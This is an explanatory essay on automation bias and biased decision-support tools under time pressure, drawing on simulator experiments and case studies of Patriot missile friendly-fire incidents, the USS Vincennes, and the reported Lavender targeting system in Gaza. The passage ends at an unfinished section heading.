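# Automation bias and biased decision tools when people must decide fast

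## What the terms mean and how the errors combine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and call it a critical challenge in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. Much of the concern is about decision-support systems, meaning software that ranks, scores or recommends while a person formally decides. Hospitals, employers, courts, police forces and armies use such software, and they often answer doubts about its accuracy by saying that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output before it takes effect.

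A person who reviews software's outputs protects others only by noticing the wrong ones. If the software errs in a consistent direction and the reviewer tends to go along with it, the error passes into the final decision with a human's approval. A reviewer with a few seconds for each case has little chance to notice the error.

### Bias in the tool and bias in its user

The word "bias" covers two different faults here. One is embedded tool bias, an error that comes from the software's data, rules or design and that recurs in the same direction or falls on the same group. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe two philosophical accounts of bias. On the first, a bias is an assumption that narrows the possibilities a reasoner has to consider, and it is neither good nor bad in itself. On the second, a bias is a systematic departure from some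 standard of correctness. The second account fits a faulty decision tool better, and its key condition is that the departure is systematic. A bathroom scale that varies by a kilogram either way is imprecise, while one that reads a kilogram heavy every morning is biased. If it reads heavy only for tall people, its bias falls on a group. A single weighing is not enough to distinguish these three faults, and neither is a single recommendation from a decision tool.

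Automation bias is a bias in the person using a tool. In *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

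Automation bias overlaps with complacency and anchoring, and researchers often mention the three together. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated process. An operator can be complacent for months without making a mistake, as long as the machine works. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or hypothesis on later judgments, and that figure or hypothesis need not come from a machine. A doctor who reads a program's list of likely diagnoses, examines the patient properly and still stays too close to the top of the list has anchored on it. Jovchevski and colleagues remark that automation bias in clinical settings often takes this form. An anchored person has already looked at the evidence, so telling them to look at it will not fix the problem.

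Justified trust is hard to separate from automation bias because they usually produce the same behaviour. Suppose a tool is right in 94 cases out of 100, its user alone would be right in 80, and the user has nothing else to go on. The user should follow the tool every time, even though six of the decisions will be wrong. For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues make contrary evidence part of the concept. A pilot who obeys a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if no contrary reading is available.

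A high rate of agreement between reviewer and tool therefore proves little by itself. An override is any human decision that differs from the tool's recommendation, whether or not the human is right. If a tool errs in ten cases out of 100 and the reviewer overrides five of its recommendations, the reviewer may have corrected anywhere from none to five of the errors. The catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, is more useful, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

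Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the user is aware of it and follows the machine anyway. They connect the weak form with negligence and the strong form with misplaced deference. They exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This seems right for assigning blame, since it is odd to accuse people of failing to check when their employer gave them no time. It would be a poor rule for counting errors, though, because fast approval processes are where such workloads arise. An uncorrected error does the same harm and lowers the catch rate whether the reviewer was careless, deferential or out of time.

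People also sometimes trust machines too little. Psychologists have documented this as algorithm aversion, in which people discount or override good machine advice, often after seeing the machine make a mistake, even though it outperforms their own judgment. People therefore have no fixed disposition to obey computers. An explanation of automation bias has to allow for both tendencies, and it helps to begin with tightly controlled experiments.

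### The flight-simulator experiments

The experiments of the 1990s ruled out justified trust as an explanation by giving participants a more reliable source of information than the automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the main comparison between people with and without an aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and pressed a red or blue button whenever their aircraft passed a marker of that colour. In addition, they watched four gauges, pressing the matching button if a needle entered its red zone and a reset button if three needles did so together. They had ten seconds to respond before a needle returned to normal.

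For half of the students, an automated monitoring aid in one corner of the screen announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The other half had only the map and gauges. The eight flights included 100 events in total. The aid did not announce six that called for a response, and for another six it gave a direction that the map or gauges contradicted.

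On the six unannounced events, the aided students missed 2.44 on average, or 41%. The unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. There is no unaided figure to set beside this last one, since nobody can obey a direction that never came. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her own averages work out at 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account of the version published in 1999, gives the 41% error rate that matches them.)

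The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. This is a rough calculation, since people would presumably start to distrust an aid that failed so often, but it shows why a tool can improve average performance and still leave its users much worse at handling its mistakes.

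On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who believed that the aid was improving their accuracy and had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. In the table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more bad directions made fewer errors, as one would expect, although Skitka's prose summary reverses this relation. These results suggest that people can be fairly sceptical of a tool and still stop checking it.

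These participants were students working for course credit. The evidence on professional pilots is less tidy, but it is not reassuring. Mosier and colleagues put pilots of computerised cockpits through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Aviation Today describes trials on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays close to those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down because of the message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

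That result has no comparison group, so we cannot tell how many pilots would have shut down the engine for some other reason. An earlier experiment, which Jovchevski and colleagues attribute to Mosier and others in 1992, did have one. Pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire using either a traditional checklist or an automated one that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. With the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with the traditional one. Since 25% made the mistake without any automated prompting, only the other 50 percentage points can reasonably be attributed to the automation. Experience does not seem to protect pilots either. In the 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

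Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error in Skitka's test of 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring while working through multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six events that the aid did not announce (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions (commission errors). Adding the word "Verify" to each direction did not significantly help, and neither did telling students in training that they must check every direction. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and people's tendency to make them followed 2.59 wrong directions on average, against 3.84 under the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

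Feeling accountable may help more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots in which participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But this compares people who reported feeling accountable with people who did not, and careful people may be more inclined to report it.

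### Attention as the common thread

Skitka and Mosier argued that people follow an aid they know to be imperfect, even with perfect instruments in front of them, because they avoid mental effort where they can and the aid offers a shortcut. Others put more weight on an exaggerated belief in the machine's abilities. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which had developed separately, and proposed a single model of both, centred on attention.

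The reasoning is roughly that an operator with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them. When a reliable aid covers one task, checking it nearly always turns out to be unnecessary, so the operator shifts attention to tasks that have no aid. As long as the aid works, nothing reveals that the checking has lapsed, and the habit grows stronger. When the aid fails, the operator is looking elsewhere. A missing alert then leads to an omission error, and a bad recommendation leads to a commission error. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

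If this account is right, most people who follow a bad recommendation will not have looked at the evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that can test this. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule while an aid diagnosed its faults. The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds, so the experimenters could tell which readings each person had consulted before accepting a diagnosis. In earlier experiments of this type, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened the readings that would have exposed the error, and only a minority accepted the diagnosis after a complete check.

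Manzey and colleagues concluded that a commission error can happen in three ways. The user may not finish checking, may check but discount what the readings show, or may open the right readings without taking them in, which the experimenters compare to looking but not seeing. More time might help a user who would otherwise have skipped the check, but it would do little for one who saw the contrary reading and decided to trust the aid. Experience with the aid also matters. In their second experiment, a failure of the aid affected participants more than a run of reliable service did.

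Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency as occurring when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in medical work with only one task, such as reading a scan for signs of cancer. Automation bias can therefore occur without competing tasks, which qualifies the attention account. This matters for people who approve a queue of recommendations, since many of them have nothing else to do at that moment.

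The form of the advice also matters. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane and left the response to the pilot, while another also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were right and made them worse than unaided decisions when they were wrong, but the harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and others found much the same in 2007 for simulated military command decisions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report that compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing, also says the interface contributes to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots. On this evidence, people seem to defer more to a tool that gives them a verdict to approve than to one that displays its findings.

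### How the two biases multiply

So far the tool's errors have been errors that fell on nobody in particular. Embedded tool bias changes that, and a little arithmetic shows how it combines with deference. Let e be the share of a group's cases in which the tool errs, and let c be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The share of the group's cases in which the tool's error survives into the decision is then

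e(1 − c).

If a tool gets 100 of a group's 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, 50 people receive a wrong decision.

Suppose the tool errs in 10% of group A's cases and 4% of group B's, so it treats the two groups unequally before anyone reviews its output.

| Catch rate for A | Catch rate for B | Errors reaching A | Errors reaching B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no effective review) | 0% | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
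| 50% | 50% | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 3.6% | 5.4 points |
| 20% | 50% | 8% | 2% | 6 points |

When the reviewer is equally vigilant for both groups, the gap after review is the tool's own gap multiplied by (1 − c). A catch rate of 50% halves the gap from 6 points to 3, while a catch rate of 10% only reduces it to 5.4. In both cases review reduces the number of people harmed, but members of group A remain two and a half times as likely as members of group B to suffer an uncorrected error.

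In the last and more troubling row of the table, the reviewer catches 20% of the errors about group A and 50% of those about group B. Both groups are better off than they would be without review, but the gap between their error rates is again 6 points, as it was with the tool alone, and the ratio has risen from 2.5 to 4. Review widens the gap whenever it removes errors from a larger share of group B's cases than of group A's. With these error rates, that happens when the catch rate for A is less than two-fifths of the catch rate for B. If the reviewer caught only 10% of A's errors and still caught half of B's, review would widen the gap to 7 points.

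Catch rates might differ in this way because the files on group A are thinner, or because the reviewer knows less about the lives they describe. They might also differ because of selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice more readily when it fits one's stereotype or prior view. The formula only shows what would follow if selective adherence occurred, and how often it does is an empirical question.

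The formula also omits correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If w is the share of correct outputs overridden, the full rate of wrong decisions is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w, and the second term can easily be larger than the first. Suppose the tool is wrong in 4% of cases in group B, and the reviewer catches half of those errors but also overrides 5% of the correct outputs. The missed errors come to 2% of cases and the wrong overrides to 4.8%, so 6.8% of decisions are wrong, which is more than if the tool had decided alone. A high catch rate therefore doesn't prove that the review is good, because a reviewer could achieve one by rejecting nearly every output.

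The values of e and c may not be independent. A tool may go wrong mostly on cases that people also find hard, and then a catch rate measured on easy, planted errors will overstate how often reviewers catch the tool's real errors. The errors planted in the simulator experiments were easy to catch, because an accurate gauge on the same screen exposed each one. Even so, the aided students' catch rate works out to only 59% for events that the aid failed to announce and 35% for its wrong directions.

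Those figures come from people who had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. Skitka did not vary the limit, so the figures cannot show what a shorter or longer one would have done. One comparison that Manzey and colleagues cite hints that a deadline need not discourage checking. Participants whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it within a fixed interval spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than participants whose aid only recommended actions. But the amount of time pressure and the kind of aid changed together, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible. The early experiments therefore leave open whether c falls when people must decide faster, and whether it falls further for some groups than for others. The cases from war, medicine, hiring and policing have to test this.

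## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system that the US Army took to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its basic unit, the battery, has a radar, launchers and a control station from which a crew runs them. During the invasion, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. In both cases the system falsely reported an incoming enemy missile, and people at the controls acted on the report. These were commission errors, like those pilots made in simulators, but the Patriot crews believed they were under attack.

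### An automatic mode borrowed from nuclear defence

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the crews came to rely on the software. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among aircraft, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies found the software too "brittle" for this, meaning that it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and in its first guidance the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

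That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews had to defend against Scud ballistic missiles. Scuds arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there were no losses, and the Army became confident in the system. It then cut the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept relying on the automatic mode, but by his own account it had no effect.

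In 2003 the Patriot system's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the airspace above about 60 Patriot units.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, it appeared on the radar of a Patriot battery whose crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

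Patriot's software recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, and the descending Tornado fitted its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, got no reply, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

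The system's built-in error was in its classification criteria, which were very broad because they were meant to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria reduce the risk of missing a missile, but they make the system more likely to classify friendly aircraft as missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the problem. The Army had neither corrected it nor included it in operator training.

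Several things that might have exposed the mistake also failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew had no warning of it. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it might not have answered in either mode. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

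The crew did check, but the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the features the software used to classify a track as a missile. When the crew sent a query and heard nothing, they were largely seeing the same fault a second time. In Skitka's simulator, by contrast, the gauges were accurate whether or not the aid was working.

It is therefore debatable whether this crew showed automation bias in the strict sense that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, which requires available evidence against the machine. The crew had little such evidence. Waiting would probably have produced some, because the board judged that the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on teaching them to recognise generic threats instead of false alarms. A crew that waits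 may also be killed if a real anti-radiation missile is approaching. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra human check before any Patriot fired. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this seemingly sensible safeguard helped cause the second shootdown.

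On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected what appeared to be a missile heading for it and the troops it was defending. The reports reinforced one another, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The Post's reading is that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

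Hawley gives a different account of the last step. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready therefore engaged the track immediately. Central Command's wording seems closer to this version than to the Post's. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC report and so a weak source, quotes the investigators as writing that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that this broke proper procedure. If Hawley is right, a human gave the order that released the missiles without realising that it was a decision to fire.

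There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He thinks that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker as it approaches a target, searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft. Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that when two similar radars in the same operating mode follow one aircraft, their pulses can create a "ghost" missile that neither would have detected alone. He presented this as a guess, but Ding also describes ghost tracks of this kind in the F/A-18 case. The operators were right to look for corroboration, but the second battery's report misled them. If Postol's explanation is correct, that report did not independently confirm the first, because both could have come from the same interference.

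This fault differed from the one that killed the Tornado's crew, but both made Patriots show missiles where there were friendly aircraft. According to CBS-11 News (2004), a reporter travelling with a Patriot battery gathered evidence that its radars were showing friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them, and between the two shootdowns a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery that had locked on to the aircraft, without hurting anyone.

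### Trust as a matter of training

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the US Secretary of Defense, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, but there were none. Over 30 days, crews engaged nine ballistic missiles among those 41,000 friendly sorties, which the Board put at about 4,000 sorties per missile.

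Because of that ratio, a system could seem highly reliable and still be dangerous to trust. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they fired at only 11 targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. (Ding's figure of 25% also counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.) When real targets are this rare, even a tiny rate of false classification can make up a large part of what a crew sees as threats. The Board's public summary gives no count of the false tracks that crews correctly ignored, so we cannot work out how often they caught these errors.

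Hawley criticizes the Army more than its soldiers. After the war a general asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He answered, in effect, that people are very bad at this and that the Army had made matters worse by trusting the system naively, training crews through rote drills, and judging them ready once they could complete the drills. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control. He also disagreed with an Army board that wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the F/A-18 engagement, because he thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says he predicted the disaster, which may bias his account, but the British inquiry and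 the Defense Science Board both agree with him that crews had learned to trust the software.

The Defense Science Board and Ding disagree about how much better crews could have done. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had to override a classification. He puts more weight on how the Army bought the software: the contractor settled the design early, and soldiers tested it only when it was too late to change. Ding seems largely right about the Tornado, because the crew had one minute to decide and no good second source of information. His argument is less convincing for the F/A-18, where a tactical director who understood the automatic mode could have avoided giving the fatal order.

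### The USS Vincennes and the limits of distrust

Even if excessive trust in the software killed these airmen, an earlier disaster suggests that crews should not rely on their own judgment instead. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked and classified aircraft automatically. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

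This time the machine's data were largely right. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them at high speed. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the aircraft was climbing inside a civilian air corridor at between 400 and 475 miles an hour, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports. The airliner did not answer radio challenges but was transmitting the correct civilian identification code, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The USS Sides, another American warship nearby, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

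The Navy and Congress attributed much of this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit that expectation. The crew did not trust the computer too much. Ding cites a Newsweek investigation in which a fellow officer recalled that the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

The display was also partly to blame. It did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the change themselves during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding this indicator. There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new number, and its old one went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a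 carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received correct figures for the wrong plane, which was descending. Others think someone misread the decreasing distance as a decreasing altitude.

The Vincennes case is therefore not an exact opposite of the Patriot cases. If the track-number account is correct, the crew believed the computer's data but misunderstood what the data described. On any of these accounts, though, a general instruction to be more sceptical of Aegis would not have saved the airliner. The crew needed to give the altitude, speed and civilian code more weight than their expectation of an attack. A reviewer is a useful check on a machine only if the reviewer's judgment is more accurate than the machine's output when the two disagree, and that is hard to achieve in a few minutes under fire.

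### The case for automatic fire

Automation also worked as the Army intended. Patriot units fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The consequences of failure were clear from 1991, when a Scud got past Patriot because of a software timing error and killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

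Some critics thought the official record was too flattering. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes an analysis that started from 23 documented Iraqi launches and subtracted nine interceptions, one missile that blew itself up and four that were out of range, leaving nine that, by its count, Patriot should have stopped but did not. But according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a Central Command spokeswoman said crews had chosen not to fire at six missiles because of where those missiles were going to land. This may account for most of the nine, if the two counts cover the same missiles.

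Despite his criticism, Hawley would keep the automatic mode. Operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed by many ballistic missiles at once, and trusting the system too little would then lead to deaths. He complains that Patriot offers too little between full automation and human approval of every shot. Once the system is in automatic mode, operators have few chances to influence its decisions. The need for speed in a mass attack does not justify broad criteria for a lone track that might be a Tornado, and in the Tornado case the system did leave the decision to a crew.

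### What changed after the shootdowns

The quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from the batteries. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who could not tell a missile from an aeroplane needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, tightened the rules so that batteries could fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

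The British changes focused on IFF failures. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, including how to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. But he found that training was not substantially longer, and that soldiers still moved on before becoming expert. In operational tests of newer Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 kept happening, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

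## Lavender and the approval of targets in Gaza

The Patriot crews had to decide quickly because they thought a missile was heading for them. The Israeli intelligence officers who approved bombing targets in Gaza in late 2023 were not under that kind of threat, but one of them says he gave each name about 20 seconds. The names came from Lavender, software that scored Palestinians on how likely they were to be militants. The software became public through Abraham's *Lavender*, an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published on 3 April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and helped generate targets with AI. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of what they said, and most of the public evidence on how officers used Lavender is anonymous testimony.

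### How a score became a target

The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted about 240. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one first. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, and Israel had not routinely tracked most of the junior members.

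Lavender was meant to find members of Hamas and a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers gave it information about known members. The software identified features that these people shared, searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. According to a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, the things that could raise a person's score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files. Some of these are poor signs of militancy during a war, when, as one of Abraham's sources pointed out, Palestinians change phones all the time because they lose them or hand them to relatives.

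The army had to choose a threshold rating above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that when the army ran short of targets, superiors shouted for more and officers lowered the threshold. B. said the often-quoted figure of 37,000 names was the peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like the known militants, so one would expect more mistakes among the added names than among the original ones.

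The training data may have made these mistakes more likely. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, to include civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on these people's phone records will tend to pick out others with similar records. If the source is right, Lavender had a built-in bias against civilians whose jobs put them in regular contact with Hamas's government.

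### The sample that opened the way

At first, officers used Lavender as one aid among several. About two weeks into the war, Abraham reports, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that it had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

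A sample of several hundred names is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. With 300 names, chance alone would leave the true rate between about 7% and 13%. The definition of a correct result is a bigger problem than sample size. B. described the other 10% as people who were not in Hamas's military wing at all, but "affiliation with Hamas" could cover many more people than the military wing. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result, and the real share of wrongly chosen people would have been higher than 10%. The figure also applies only to the threshold in force at the time, which the army later changed.

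### What a check for sex can catch

According to Abraham's sources, the only identity check the army required for a junior target was to confirm that he was a man. Neither armed group has women in its military wing, so any woman marked as a target had to be a mistake. B. said he could tell a man from his voice, and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A later estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill did not test whether the target was a militant.

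This check can expose only a few of the mistakes that the officers described.

| Why the name is wrong | Caught by confirming a man? | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's phone is now with his wife | Yes | The voice alone |
| The phone is now with his son, his brother or a stranger | No | Finding out who uses it now |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | Other identifying details |
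| A police officer or civil defence worker has contacts like a militant's | No | Separate evidence of what he does |
| A former member has left Hamas | No | Recent evidence of activity |

B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from phones that had been passed to other men. Officers checked only that the voice was male, so they should have caught nearly all of the wrongly listed women, but they caught none of the wrongly listed men. Spending five minutes on this check instead of 20 seconds would not have changed which men they approved.

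Even in a proper review, an officer would find it hard to recognize that a man is a civilian if his communications resemble a militant's. His file would contain the same calls and contacts that gave him a high score, and they would look just as suspicious to the officer. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem when it checked for a friendly signal that the software had already counted as missing. To catch this kind of error, an officer needs evidence from another source, such as an informant who knows what the man does for a living.

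After a strike, officers had little chance to learn they had been wrong. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to find out who had died. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this assessment for junior targets to save time, so officers often did not know whether a strike had killed the intended man. Failures had the stronger effect on participants in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, so officers who never heard about failures would have had little reason to become more careful.

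### 37,000 names at 20 seconds each

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake.

These products are arithmetic on the reported figures, not counts of strikes. The 37,000 was a changing total of potential targets, the 20 seconds was one officer's account of his own work, and nobody has shown that the army bombed everyone on the list. The 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths either. The officers said the army usually attacked these men at home at night, when their families were there, and two of them said it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike on a listed man could therefore kill many people, whether or not he was listed correctly.

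A 10% error rate on the list can mean a much lower error rate across the population. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, Lavender would have wrongly listed only about one in 600 of the Gaza residents who did not belong on it. The Patriot systems' false identifications of missiles followed the same pattern.

### The Israeli military's account

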